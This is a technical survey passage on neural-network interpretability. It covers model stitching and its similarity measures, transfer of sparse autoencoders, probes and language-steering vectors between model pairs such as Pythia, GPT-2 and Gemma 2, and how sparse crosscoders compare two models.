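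Researchers who want a useful hybrid more than a fair comparison can choose a more powerful stitch. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) found that a small nonlinear network generally beat a single matrix on image classification and segmentation, but a more expressive stitch often did worse than the small network. *BridgeKV* (2026) uses a stitch to let a language model with 8 billion parameters read a prompt and one with 1 billion write the answer. The stitch translates the vectors that the models store for their attention layers, rather than the residual stream. A linear map provided most of what the smaller model could use, scoring 64.4 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with reference answers, compared with 67.0 for the best nonlinear design.

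### The penalty is a scalar and the map is not

A stitching experiment produces a map and, for each pair of layers, a penalty. Swapping the sender and the receiver gives a second map and a second penalty, which may differ from the first.

The structured part of stitching's output is the map, but many papers report only the penalty. Lenc and Vedaldi report their stitching results as a table of error rates, and Bansal and colleagues report theirs mostly as curves of test error by layer. The penalty is a single number, like CKA, but its units are easier to interpret. A penalty of 3 percentage points has a practical meaning, whereas it is hard to say what the difference between a CKA of 0.8 and one of 0.9 means.

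A stitching map can give information that CKA doesn't. In the earlier example, representation X had 100 uncorrelated directions, Y had the same 100 plus one more, and their CKA was 0.995. If Y is the sender, the ideal stitch is a matrix with 101 rows and 100 columns that copies the shared directions and has a row of zeros for the extra one. The penalty is zero. If X is the sender, the matrix has a column of zeros instead, and the receiver doesn't get its 101st direction. The penalty then depends on how much the receiver's late layers use that direction, so it could be negligible or very large. CKA is symmetric, so it is 0.995 in both cases. The zeros also identify the extra direction, so a researcher could look up the inputs on which it is active.

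Bansal and colleagues point out that a stitch can also ignore random noise, which lowers CKA, by giving it a weight of zero.

Real stitching matrices are much harder to interpret. Csiszárik and colleagues pushed the entries of their matrices toward zero to see whether each unit in the receiver needed only a few units from the sender. Once 80–90% of the entries were zero, the accuracy of direct matching dropped drastically. Maps trained on the task loss lost less accuracy, but the researchers still conclude that the relationship between two representations is typically not a pairing of neurons.

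The maps may not be unique either. Csiszárik and colleagues trained stitching maps for the same pair of networks from different random starting points and kept those that reached at least 80% of the receiver's accuracy. A weighted average of two such maps also worked at most layers, but at the first three it often didn't, even though both maps worked well separately. A single entry in one of these matrices may therefore reflect the starting point more than anything about the two networks. It seems safer to take a direction that researchers already understand in one network, send it through the map and test the result in the other.

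### Stitching a small language model to a large one

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used maps in this way. They stitched three pairs of language models, each from a single family: Pythia with 70 and 160 million parameters, GPT-2 small and medium, and Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters. From here on, A is the smaller model in a pair and B is the larger. To decide where to stitch, they fixed a layer in A and picked the layer in B that scored highest on SVCCA, a scalar measure of similarity.

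They trained one affine map up from A to B and another down from B to A:

$$T_\uparrow(h_A) = h_A P_\uparrow + b_\uparrow, \qquad T_\downarrow(h_B) = h_B P_\downarrow + b_\downarrow$$

Activations are row vectors here, so the matrices multiply them from the right. Training used direct matching, since the task loss would have required gradients through the late layers of both models. For each token, the objective was

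$$\begin{aligned}
&\text{MSE}(T_\uparrow(h_A),\, h_B) + \text{MSE}(T_\downarrow(h_B),\, h_A) \\
&+ \alpha\,\text{MSE}(T_\downarrow(T_\uparrow(h_A)),\, h_A) + \alpha\,\text{MSE}(T_\uparrow(T_\downarrow(h_B)),\, h_B)
\end{aligned}$$

where MSE is the mean squared error. The terms with α are the *inversion* terms, which reward the two maps for undoing each other. Chen and colleagues set α to 1 after finding that it struck a good balance between the different losses. The maps can't invert each other perfectly, because B's activations have more dimensions than A's and some information has to go missing on the way down.

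They then measured the next-token loss on held-out web text:

| Model pair | A alone | B alone | A into B | B into A | A to B and back | B to A and back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 | 3.62 | 3.29 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 3.07 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.53 | 2.66 |

Stitching Gemma 2 2B into 9B raises the receiver's loss from 2.36 to 3.28, while stitching 9B into 2B raises it only from 2.52 to 2.73. The loss is the average negative log probability of the correct token, so the geometric mean of that probability falls by a factor of about 2.5 in the first case and 1.2 in the second.

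Chen and colleagues describe the stitched models' performance as close to the original, which is fair for Gemma in the downward direction and GPT-2 in the upward one. But the upward Gemma hybrid predicts text considerably worse than the 2B model does on its own, even though it contains the late layers of a better model.

They explain the asymmetry by saying that the smaller model is the bottleneck. The larger model's activations probably contain most of the information the smaller model uses. When stitching goes the other way, the 9B model's late layers run on activations that lack some of the information those layers normally use, like the 101st direction in the example above.

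A's smaller number of dimensions seems to account for only a minority of the increase in loss. It confines the upward map's output to a subspace of B's activation space with as many dimensions as A. Sending B's own activations down to A's space and back up imposes the same limit, but for Gemma this raises the loss by only 0.30, compared with 0.92 when A's activations are mapped up. Most of the increase therefore seems to come from what A's activations contain and how they encode it. The comparison is imperfect, because the inversion terms train the maps for round trips, and the downward map could preserve information in directions that A itself hardly uses.

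The asymmetry also depends partly on what each hybrid is compared with. In all three pairs, the loss rises more when the larger model is the receiver, but the larger model also starts from a lower loss. When the two hybrids are compared with each other, the upward hybrid has the lower loss for Pythia (3.99 against 4.21) and GPT-2 (3.08 against 3.35). Only Gemma's upward hybrid is worse on both comparisons.

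### Transferring a whole sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder trained on one network usually fails on another, as McCann's experiments with copies of Pythia showed. With a map in each direction, researchers can move the whole dictionary without training a new one. Take an SAE for model A:

$$f = \sigma(h_A W_e + b_e), \qquad \hat h_A = f W_d + b_d$$

where σ is ReLU or a similar function. To use it on model B, send B's activation down to A, run the SAE there and send the reconstruction back up. Replacing $h_A$ with $h_B P_\downarrow + b_\downarrow$ in the encoder gives

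$$f = \sigma\big((h_B P_\downarrow + b_\downarrow)W_e + b_e\big) = \sigma\big(h_B\,(P_\downarrow W_e) + (b_\downarrow W_e + b_e)\big)$$

and applying the upward map to the reconstruction gives

$$\hat h_B = (f W_d + b_d)P_\uparrow + b_\uparrow = f\,(W_d P_\uparrow) + (b_d P_\uparrow + b_\uparrow)$$

These two equations have exactly the form of an SAE for B, with the parameters

$$W_e' = P_\downarrow W_e, \quad b_e' = b_\downarrow W_e + b_e, \quad W_d' = W_d P_\uparrow, \quad b_d' = b_d P_\uparrow + b_\uparrow$$

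The downward map translates the directions that detect features, and the upward map translates the directions that rebuild the activation. The derivation works because the stitches are affine. These four parameters couldn't absorb a nonlinear stitch, so part of it would remain as a separate step between B and the SAE.

In the example from the introduction, network B was a copy of network A rotated by a quarter turn. B's activation on French text was (0, 2), which A's SAE wrongly identified as computer code. Here $P_\uparrow$ is the quarter turn and $P_\downarrow$ reverses it. The transferred encoder correctly computes f = (2, 0, 0) for this activation, and the decoder vector for French becomes (0, 1), which is B's French direction.

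In real models, the SAEs reconstruct activations much less accurately after the transfer. For Pythia, the original SAE left 17% of the variance in A's activations unexplained, and the transferred SAE left 52% of the variance in B's unexplained. The figures were 11% and 39% for GPT-2, and 21% and 42% for Gemma. Chen and colleagues say the transferred SAEs do better than random but certainly worse than an SAE trained fully on B. One reason for the loss is the bottleneck in dimensions, since the transferred features can't detect or rebuild anything outside the subspace that the maps reach.

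A transferred SAE is more useful as a starting point for training a new one. On Pythia 160M, training from the transferred SAE reached around 90% explained variance with 30–50% less computation than training from scratch. This includes the computation for the stitch, which takes about 1% as much as a full SAE training run. The transferred features also rotated less during training than randomly initialized ones, which suggests that the transfer had placed many of them near their final positions.

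The saving applies only if an SAE for the small model already exists or is needed anyway. By the paper's estimates, training one for Pythia 70M takes 8.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, and a full run for Pythia 160M takes 1.2 × 10¹⁷. Even a 50% saving on the larger run (6 × 10¹⁶) would be less than the compute needed to train the small SAE. As a side effect, features that never activated in the small model's SAE tended to stay inactive in the new one.

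### Transferring probes and steering vectors

A stitch can also transfer single directions between models. A *probe* is a simple classifier that detects a concept in a model's activations, such as whether a text is positive or negative. To use A's probe on B, researchers map B's activations into A's activation space with the stitch, then apply the probe.

Chen and colleagues tested this on the Pythia pair with eight classification datasets. A probe trained on all of the 70M model's activations worked about as well on the 160M model's mapped activations as a probe trained directly on the 160M model. They also tested sparse probes, which use between 1 and 50 SAE features. On most datasets, these beat probes on random features without retraining, but they did poorly at classifying programming code and natural languages. When the researchers kept the transferred features and retrained only the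 probe, they recovered nearly the full accuracy. The transferred features still contained the information needed in those two areas, but the old probe no longer weighted them correctly.

Steering is a stricter test, because the transferred direction has to change what the model does. For each of 20 European languages, Chen and colleagues subtracted the average activation on English text from the average on the other language and scaled the result to length 1. This gave a steering vector v. At every token, they then replaced the activation h with

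$$h' = h + (\bar z - \langle h, v\rangle)\,v$$

which sets the component of h along v to $\bar z$, its average value on text in the target language. To transfer v from A to B they computed $vP_\uparrow$ and left out the constant $b_\uparrow$, which cancels when one mapped activation is subtracted from another. They then rescaled the vector and measured $\bar z$ again in the new model. Success was the share of answers in the target language on 163 prompts, none of which asked for that language.

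These are the results for six of the languages, with "native" for vectors computed in the model that they steer:

| Language | 2B, native | 2B, transferred from 9B | 9B, native | 9B, transferred from 2B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German | 81% | 79% | 85% | 83% |
| French | 83% | 77% | 9% | 69% |
| Swedish | 69% | 48% | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 85% | 48% | 87% | 4% |
| Hungarian | 72% | 6% | 2% | 1% |
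| Latvian | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

To summarise the results across all the languages, Chen and colleagues divided the transferred vector's success rate by the native vector's and capped the ratio at 1. The ratios cluster near 0 and near 1, so transfer appears either to work or to fail.

Part of this pattern comes from how the paper computes the ratio. In the 9B model, nine of the 20 native vectors worked on fewer than 10% of prompts. French gets the maximum ratio of 1 because its native vector barely works, and Latvian gets 0 because the paper counts 0/0 as 0. Romanian also gets 1, although its transferred vector worked on only 1% of prompts and its native vector on none.

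The ratios for the 2B model are easier to trust because every native vector worked on at least 19% of prompts. Eight languages have ratios below 0.1, six have ratios above 0.8, and the other six are spread between them, so the languages still form two groups, but less distinctly. German, French, Spanish, Italian, Dutch and Portuguese transferred well in both directions.

The French result also shows that a vector transferred from another model can work better than a native one. The 9B model evidently has a direction that makes it answer in French, and the researchers found it more successfully through the 2B model than by averaging the 9B model's own activations.

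Languages that are more common in the web text used to train the stitch transferred better. This may reflect a limitation of the stitch more than a difference between the models. Latvian hardly appears in such text, so an error in its direction adds almost nothing to the mean squared error, and training does little to correct it. The 2B model has a working Latvian direction, since the native vector steers half of its answers. Training the stitch on multilingual text would show whether the stitch causes the failure.

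Steering the two models' chat versions to follow formatting instructions gave weaker results, especially when the steering vectors were transferred from the small model to the large one. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because the text used to train the stitch lacked the special tokens that mark turns in a chat. Some instructions also had only about ten examples, so their steering vectors were probably noisy. *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, by Huang, Huang and colleagues, also uses a linear transformation to relate steering vectors in different language models, so support for the general approach isn't limited to the Gemma pair.

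### Which features transfer well

Chen and colleagues also measured how well each SAE feature transferred separately. For every token, they multiplied the feature's activation by how much its decoder vector directly raises the score of the actual next token. They then correlated these products between the original feature in A and the transferred feature in B. A high correlation means the two features are active in similar places and affect predictions similarly.

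To sort the features into types, they had a language model rewrite each sentence five times with the same grammar and punctuation but unrelated content. They labelled a feature *structural* if it was active somewhere in the original and in all five rewrites, and *semantic* otherwise. A feature for the last comma in a list would be structural, and a feature for food would be semantic. The method makes some mistakes, such as labelling a feature for the word "but" as structural because the rewrites keep that word.

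Structural features transferred fairly consistently, while many semantic features were at the top of the range and many at the bottom. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may use their additional dimensions mainly for more specific meanings, while the dimensions for basic language modelling stay similar. In their appendix, they mention another possible cause, which is that structural features tend to be active on more tokens, so preserving them does more to reduce the mean squared error. This would also explain the failure on rare languages. As long as the stitches are trained by direct matching on ordinary web text, a feature that doesn't transfer could be absent from the other model or too rare for the map to have learned it.

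A few features have known functions in the network, so researchers can test whether they keep those functions after transfer. In GPT-2 small, Chen and colleagues found two *entropy features*, which have a large magnitude and write mostly to directions to which the output layer is almost insensitive. Both kept these properties after transfer to GPT-2 medium. They also found an *attention deactivation feature*, which makes an attention head attend to the first token of the text, where there is usually no useful information. After transfer, it had the same effect on one head in GPT-2 medium but the opposite effect on another, which the researchers couldn't explain.

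## Does a working stitch show that two networks represent the same things?

A low stitching penalty suggests that the sender contains the information the receiver needs, and that a simple map can convert it into the receiver's form. Bansal and colleagues argued on this basis that networks with very different internal representations would not be stitching-connected. But later experiments successfully stitched together layers that encode their inputs in different forms, and networks that rely on different information.

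### Late layers stitched into early ones

Bansal and colleagues stitched only layers at the same depth. *Model Stitching* (Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues, 2023) tried every combination of depths. They trained 16 small ResNets (image classifiers with 10 to 18 layers) on CIFAR-10, each to above 90% accuracy, and used the task loss to train stitches between all 256 ordered pairs.

The stitched network's accuracy was high whenever the sender's block was at least as deep as the receiver's, measured as a fraction of each network's length. Activations from near the end of one network worked even near the start of another. Each block of the sender had been expected to work only at a similar depth in the receiver.

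Early layers of an image classifier tend to detect generic patterns, while the last layers group images by class. A working stitch between them is therefore poor evidence that they encode images in a similar form. Hernandez and colleagues suggest two explanations for why such a stitch can work. It may only need to pass on the image's class, which can mostly be read from a late layer's activations. Or it may produce activations that are unlike the receiver's own but still lead to the right answer, which they call the *hacking hypothesis*.

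Researchers tested the hacking hypothesis by measuring how far the stitched activations were from the receiver's own, both for stitches trained on task loss and for stitches trained by direct matching. The task-loss stitches were usually farther away, but the gap was smaller and less consistent than the researchers had predicted, so they left the question open.

### Networks that rely on different information

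All these networks had learned the same task from the same images, so they could still have relied on the same information. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) trained networks that had to rely on different information. They added coloured backgrounds to the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard dataset. One network learned to name the digit when the colours were random, so it had to use shape. Another learned to name the colour when the digits were random, so shape didn't help it.

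They then stitched the colour network into the shape network, using images in which each digit always had its own colour. At every layer they tried, the hybrid was more accurate than the shape network alone.

The colour network might still have passed on traces of the digits' shapes. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues used a sender trained on plain patches of colour and a receiver trained on greyscale digits, and trained the stitch on the patches. The receiver had 99.0% accuracy on the digits, and the hybrid had 100% accuracy on the patches at every layer.

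Next they removed the sender. They drew one random vector for each of ten classes, added noise to make 6,000 samples per class, and trained a stitch from these samples into the shape network. This stitch also reached full accuracy.

In both follow-ups, the stitch learned a task that the receiver had never been trained on. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this departs from the usual procedure, which the first experiment followed. Each design therefore compensates for the other's main weakness.

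They also tried larger networks, mostly trained on ImageNet or on Stylized ImageNet, a version with altered textures that forces a network to rely on shape. These are the hybrids' accuracies by the point where the stitch enters the receiver:

| Sender → receiver | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Final linear layer | Receiver alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
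| ImageNet → Stylized | 58% | 59% | 62% | 65% | 70% | 74% | 60% |
| Stylized → ImageNet | 11% | 11% | 18% | 30% | 45% | 49% | 76% |
| ImageNet (10 classes) → birdsong | 15% | 19% | 25% | 46% | 76% | 88% | 78% |
| Clustered noise → ImageNet | 5% | 4% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 76% |

The birdsong receiver classifies images made from recordings of ten bird species. The hybrid beats it only when the stitch enters at the final linear layer, where a good result is little evidence that the two networks represent the same things. Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, prove that if the rest of the receiver is linear, a linear stitch can do exactly as well as the sender with its own best linear output layer. The birdsong result therefore mainly shows that an ImageNet network can separate ten ImageNet classes.

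The noise result is harder to dismiss, because that stitch works even though several of the receiver's blocks still have to process its output. But the noise stitch fails at the first two blocks, and the stylized sender never reaches the ImageNet receiver's accuracy, so stitching does not always work. The stylized network is only 56% accurate on its own task, which probably explains much of its failure.

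### How a stitch can succeed anyway

Smith and colleagues think these stitches work because the sender's activations form well-separated clusters, one per class. When they increased the noise around their random clusters, accuracy fell.

Some linear algebra shows why clusters are enough. Let the cluster centres be $c_1, \dots, c_K$, and pick any K activations $t_1, \dots, t_K$ that the receiver classifies correctly. If the centres are linearly independent, there is a matrix T with

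$$c_k T = t_k \quad \text{for every } k$$

If ten clusters are centered on random vectors in a space with hundreds of dimensions, those vectors are almost certainly linearly independent, so a single matrix can move each cluster to a region where the receiving network gives the right answer. A convolutional stitch has less freedom because it uses the same matrix at every position in the image.

Smith and colleagues also stitched a network to itself and trained the stitch on labels shifted by one, so that an image of a 7 counted as an 8. This worked too, especially in the later layers. The stitch could evidently turn each class's activations into ones that the receiver classifies as a different class.

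This trick works only when there are few possible answers. A language model gives probabilities for tens of thousands of tokens at every position, so sending each input to one of ten convenient activations would not be enough. Chen and colleagues also trained their language-model stitches by direct matching, so this objection applies less to their results.

### Task loss against activation matching

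Suppose a receiver separates cats from dogs, and its activations at the stitched layer have two coordinates. The first is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. The second is 3 for bright photos and −3 for dark ones, and the later layers ignore it. The sender's activations have one coordinate, which is 1 for indoor photos and −1 for outdoor ones.

If every cat in the dataset is indoors and every dog is outdoors, the stitch a → (a, 0) gives perfect accuracy, although the sender doesn't detect cats. The stitch a → (100a, 0) also gives perfect accuracy, although it produces activations far from any of the receiver's own. The two stitches have nearly the same task loss.

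Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, looked for this problem in ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. For each layer, they asked which layer of the same network was most similar to it. The right answer is the layer itself. They then asked the same question across networks with different seeds, where the right answer is the layer at the same depth. The table gives the share of right answers, with chance levels calculated from the 8 blocks in each ResNet and 12 in each transformer:

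| Measure | Same network, ResNet | Same network, transformer | Different seeds, ResNet | Different seeds, transformer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of task-loss stitch | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Accuracy of direct-matching stitch | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Distance left by direct matching | 100% | 100% | 93% | 25% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |
| Chance | 12.5% | 8% | 12.5% | 8% |

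With task-loss stitching, a layer often scored as more similar to a different layer than to itself. Direct matching never produced this error, but its stitches did little better than chance at pairing layers across transformers.

Balogh and Jelasity then tested the hacking hypothesis more directly. For each receiving layer, they trained a detector to distinguish the layer's activations on CIFAR-10 images from its activations on unrelated images. In most cases, the detector could completely separate the activations produced by task-loss stitches from the receiver's own. This happened even for some layers stitched to themselves, where training started from the identity map, which already reproduced the activations exactly. When direct-matching stitches had high accuracy, the detector could not tell their activations from the receiver's own.

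This is good evidence that training on task loss produces unusual activations, but weaker evidence that the unusual part causes the high accuracy, because a detector can also respond to directions that don't affect the receiver's output.

Researchers also disagree about what a failed stitch means. Balogh and Jelasity argue that task-loss stitching can still show that two representations are *not* functionally similar. Smith and colleagues reply that training may have missed a good map. A failure is stronger evidence of a real difference if it persists across several learning rates and starting points.

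Direct matching has the opposite fault of counting differences that don't matter to the receiver. In the cat example, if brightness is unrelated to the setting, the best match is a → (a, 0). This leaves 90% of the variance in the receiver's activations unexplained, so the two representations look very different when judged by distance, even though the receiver uses none of what is missing. Running the receiver on the matched activations corrects the error in this example, because accuracy is still perfect, but it wouldn't help with the low-dimensional maps discussed earlier.

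Balogh and Jelasity therefore recommend training the stitch by direct matching and scoring it by the hybrid's accuracy. Following Ding and colleagues, they compared this score with the accuracy of simple classifiers trained on the same representations. Across two kinds of test, two architectures and three image datasets, the average rank correlations ranged from 0.86 to 0.98. For Procrustes distance, they ranged from 0.99 down to no significant correlation.

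A compromise called *functional latent alignment* matches the receiver's activations at the stitched layer m and at every later layer except the output. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, define it as

$$\min_T\ \mathbb{E}_x \sum_{l=m}^{k-1} C_l\, \frac{\|\tilde h_l(x) - h_l(x)\|}{\|h_l(x)\|}$$

Here k is the number of layers, $h_l(x)$ is the receiver's normal activation at layer l, $\tilde h_l(x)$ is its activation in the hybrid, and the weights $C_l$ add up to 1. In the cat example, the missing brightness counts as an error at the stitched layer but not afterwards, since the later layers don't use it. In the paper's experiments, this objective generally gave higher similarity than direct matching did.

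### Testing with inputs that the sender cannot tell apart

A better training objective doesn't remove the confusion between indoor photos and cats, because the two always appear together in the data. Athanasiadis and colleagues change the data instead. For each training image x, they start from random noise and adjust it until the sender's activation at the stitched layer is almost the same as for x. The result, x′, may look nothing like x to a person, and the receiver may represent the two very differently.

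They train the stitch on these images, using the receiver's response to x′ as the target, and test it on ordinary images. If both networks ignore the same things, the receiver responds to x′ much as it does to x, and the stitch learns roughly the usual map. If the sender detects only indoor settings, x′ needn't contain a cat, so the receiver's responses to x′ don't consistently train the stitch to turn "indoor" into "cat". Ordinary labels wouldn't work as targets, because x and x′ have the same label and nearly the same activation in the sender.

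Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched four senders into the same CIFAR-10 classifier (the receiver): the classifier itself, a copy trained from another seed, a network first trained without labels, and a network trained on images in which a coloured pixel indicated the class. They measured how closely each stitched network's predicted probabilities matched the receiver's.

With ordinary images, agreement was high in the deep layers even for the sender that relied on the pixel. This was true for every objective tested, including direct matching and functional latent alignment. With the constructed images, agreement for that sender quickly fell to chance, and the other three senders ranked in the expected order.

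They also added pixels that neither network had seen in training. Stitches trained on ordinary data learned to use these pixels, but training on the constructed images removed most of this effect.

The test may be too strict for some purposes. Networks trained in the ordinary way tend to ignore different things, so part of a drop in agreement could come from strange images that neither network would be given in practice. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no true measure of functional similarity to check their results against. They tested only image classifiers, and searching for matching inputs would be harder with text because it consists of discrete tokens.

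### A bound that runs the other way

Insulla and colleagues derive a mathematical link between similar representations and successful stitching. Let R be the receiver's own mean squared error on the task, and let $\tilde A$ be the mean squared error that remains after the best linear map from the sender's activations to the receiver's. Let κ be the largest factor by which the receiver's late layers can stretch the distance between two activations. The error of the best stitched network then satisfies

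$$R_{\text{stitch}} \le R + \kappa^2 \tilde A + 2\kappa\sqrt{\tilde A R} = \left(\sqrt{R} + \kappa\sqrt{\tilde A}\right)^2$$

If R is 0.04 and $\tilde A$ is 0.01, the bound is 0.09 when κ is 1 but 1.44 when κ is 10. The bound may therefore be too loose to be useful for a deep network whose late layers amplify small differences.

Insulla and colleagues describe this as a bound in terms of kernel alignment, the family of measures that includes CKA. But $\tilde A$ weights directions only by the receiver's variance, while CKA also uses the sender's. In the earlier example, where one network had an extra direction, $\tilde A$ is 0 if that network is the sender and 1 if it is the receiver, while CKA is the same either way. The bound, like the penalty, therefore depends on which network is the sender.

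The theorem shows that closely matching representations can be stitched. Insulla and colleagues point out that the converse need not hold, but researchers assume it does when they infer similar representations from a low penalty.

### Swapping part of an activation in both directions

An ordinary stitch replaces the receiver's whole activation, so it needs only one adequate activation for each outcome. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, describes a stricter method that swaps only part of the activation and has to work in both directions. It learns one rotation (with a scaling factor) for each network, so that the information that drives behaviour ends up in the same few coordinates in both. To test the match from network A to network B, it replaces those coordinates in B's activation with A's:

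$$h_B' = Q_B^{-1}\big((I - D)\,Q_B h_B + D\,Q_A h_A\big)$$

The activations are column vectors, $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ are the learned matrices, and $D$ keeps the chosen coordinates and sets the rest to zero. Training includes swaps from A to B, from B to A, and between different inputs within each network. The within-network swaps make the method less likely to use directions that don't affect behaviour. Grant reports the accuracy for the worst swap direction.

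Grant tested the method on small recurrent networks that read up to 20 object tokens and then had to output the same number of response tokens. The swaps needed about four coordinates to work well, while ordinary stitching was almost perfect with a rank-2 matrix. He explains that an ordinary stitch can also use directions that don't affect the sender's own behaviour.

The method also distinguished these networks from transformers trained on the same task. The transformers recompute the count at every step, so replacing one hidden state shouldn't transfer the count. As expected, the swaps worked poorly. CKA does not test for this difference, and Grant suggests that CKA overestimated the similarity of the hidden states.

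A test on language models gave less clear results. Grant fine-tuned copies of a model with 1.5 billion parameters to be either toxic or non-toxic. Toxic models matched each other better than they matched non-toxic ones, but non-toxic models didn't match each other significantly better than they matched toxic ones. Comparing an unknown model with a known non-toxic one might therefore not reveal that the unknown model is toxic. Grant also cautions that the method doesn't guarantee that swaps exclude irrelevant activity.

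### Controls to look for

A stitching study should include an untrained sender with random weights, as those by Bansal and colleagues and by Hernandez and colleagues did, but this control isn't strict enough because an untrained network doesn't sort images by class. Smith and colleagues successfully stitched clustered noise, which is sorted by class, in a case where a random network would probably fail. If noise with the right number of clusters works as well as the real sender, a low stitching penalty shows little more than that the sender separates the classes.

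Researchers should limit the map's capacity, and ideally report results for several ranks, because even a single matrix can add useful processing. When Smith and colleagues stitched the shape network to itself, its accuracy on the test images rose. That gain is a natural baseline for any claim that another network's layers improve the receiver.

Studies should report stitching results in both directions. Hernandez and colleagues found that stitching worked when late layers fed into early ones, but not when early layers fed into late ones. Smith and colleagues found that stitching the colour network into the shape network raised the shape network's accuracy, and that the reverse raised the colour network's accuracy at some layers. Such a gain, or negative penalty, can't mean that the sender has better representations, because each network would then have better representations than the other.

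Finally, the researchers should check that the stitched activations resemble the receiver's own, for instance with Balogh and Jelasity's detector. This check can miss a false match, since the stitch a → (a, 0) in the cat example may produce fairly ordinary activations from the wrong information. Testing the hybrid on photos of outdoor cats would expose that false match.

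## How does a sparse crosscoder work, and what does it output?

Chen and colleagues transferred a finished dictionary of features from one model to another, so they could find only concepts that the first model's dictionary already contained. A *sparse crosscoder* instead learns a single dictionary from both models at once. Each feature has one activation, shared by both models, and two decoder vectors, one per model. If only one model represents a concept, the feature's decoder vector for the other model can have zero length.

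Lindsey and colleagues designed crosscoders partly to follow features through the layers of a single network. A feature often stays in the residual stream for many layers, so training a separate SAE on each layer would produce many copies of it. The crosscoder equations therefore sum over layers. Summing over models instead gives the version used for model diffing.

### Two activations in, two reconstructions out

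Researchers run the same text through both models and record each token's activation at the same layer, usually one near the middle. Call the two activations $h_A$ and $h_B$. The encoder turns them into one list of feature activations:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\left(W_{enc}^A h_A + W_{enc}^B h_B + b_{enc}\right)$$

Each feature has a detecting direction in A's activation space and another in B's. The encoder adds the two readings and a constant before applying ReLU. The decoder then rebuilds each model's activation from the same list f, but with separate vectors:

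$$\hat h_A = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^A + b_{dec}^A, \qquad \hat h_B = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^B + b_{dec}^B$$

Here $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$ are the two decoder vectors of feature i. Training minimises the average over tokens of

$$\|h_A - \hat h_A\|^2 + \|h_B - \hat h_B\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\left(\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|\right)$$

The squared terms are the two models' reconstruction errors. The last term is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its weight, as in an ordinary SAE.

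In the earlier example, a French text produced the activation (2, 0) in network A and (0, 2) in network B, whose activation space was rotated a quarter turn. A crosscoder can detect French with the encoder vectors (0.5, 0) for A and (0, 0.5) for B. Each vector's dot product with its network's activation is 1, so f = 1 + 1 = 2. Multiplying f by the decoder vectors (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B rebuilds both activations exactly, without a stitch. The two directions belong to one feature because they are active on the same inputs, which is also how Lindsey and colleagues describe what makes a crosscoder feature the same in different places.

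A crosscoder is nearly the same as an ordinary SAE trained on the two activations concatenated into one vector, as a comment under *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* (Kissane and colleagues, 2024) explains. That post describes the first public crosscoder for comparing a base model with its chat version. The important difference between a crosscoder and an ordinary SAE is the penalty.

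Most implementations need to rescale the activations before training, because one model's may be longer than the other's. The longer ones would dominate the reconstruction error and also need longer decoder vectors. According to its code notes, the replication, *crosscoder model diff replication*, rescales each model's activations separately, to an average length equal to the square root of their dimension. This makes the two models' activations comparable but erases any overall difference in length. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that the chat version of Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 had longer activations than the base version, which shifted the features' relative norms towards the chat model. They read the shift as a sign that chat training amplifies representations the two models share.

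### Why the penalty adds the two lengths

An ordinary SAE usually fixes the length of every decoder vector at 1, but a crosscoder can't, because researchers want to compare the lengths. Its penalty weights each $f_i$ by the lengths of its decoder vectors, so halving $f_i$ and doubling both vectors changes neither the reconstructions nor the penalty. The ratio between the two lengths therefore matters, but their absolute values mean little.

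The lengths could enter the penalty in two ways. Lindsey and colleagues add them. The more obvious choice might be the root of the sum of squares, which is the length of the two vectors laid end to end and is what an ordinary SAE on the double-length activation would use. These are the costs of four cases when f is 1, leaving out λ:

| Case | Lengths in A and B | Sum of lengths | Root of sum of squares |
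| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One shared feature | 1 and 1 | 2 | 1.41 |
| Two exclusive features | 1 and 0, 0 and 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| One feature with a faint trace in B | 1 and 0.05 | 1.05 | 1.001 |
| One exclusive feature | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the penalty uses the root of the sum of squares, it is 1.41 for a concept represented as one shared feature and 2 for the same concept represented as two exclusive features. The penalty for sharing is almost 30% lower, so training favors shared features whether or not the two models have the concept in common. If the penalty uses the plain sum, it is the same in both cases.

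Suppose a feature's vector has length 1 in model A and 0.05 in model B. If the penalty uses the square root of the sum of the squared lengths, keeping the vector in B adds only 0.00125 to the penalty, so there is little pressure to remove it during training. If the penalty uses the sum of the lengths, keeping it adds 0.05, which is 40 times as much, and the vector will shrink to zero unless it reduces the reconstruction error by more than that. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, say that computing one length over both models doesn't produce features exclusive to one model. However, summing the lengths can also remove a direction that the other model does use, which is one reason some features wrongly appear exclusive.

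Lindsey and colleagues say the sum also has the practical advantage of making the crosscoder's loss comparable with the total loss of separately trained SAEs, because it penalizes each model's vectors separately. They still recommend considering the root of the sum of squares when nobody needs model-specific features, since it gives a better trade-off between accuracy and the total number of active features.

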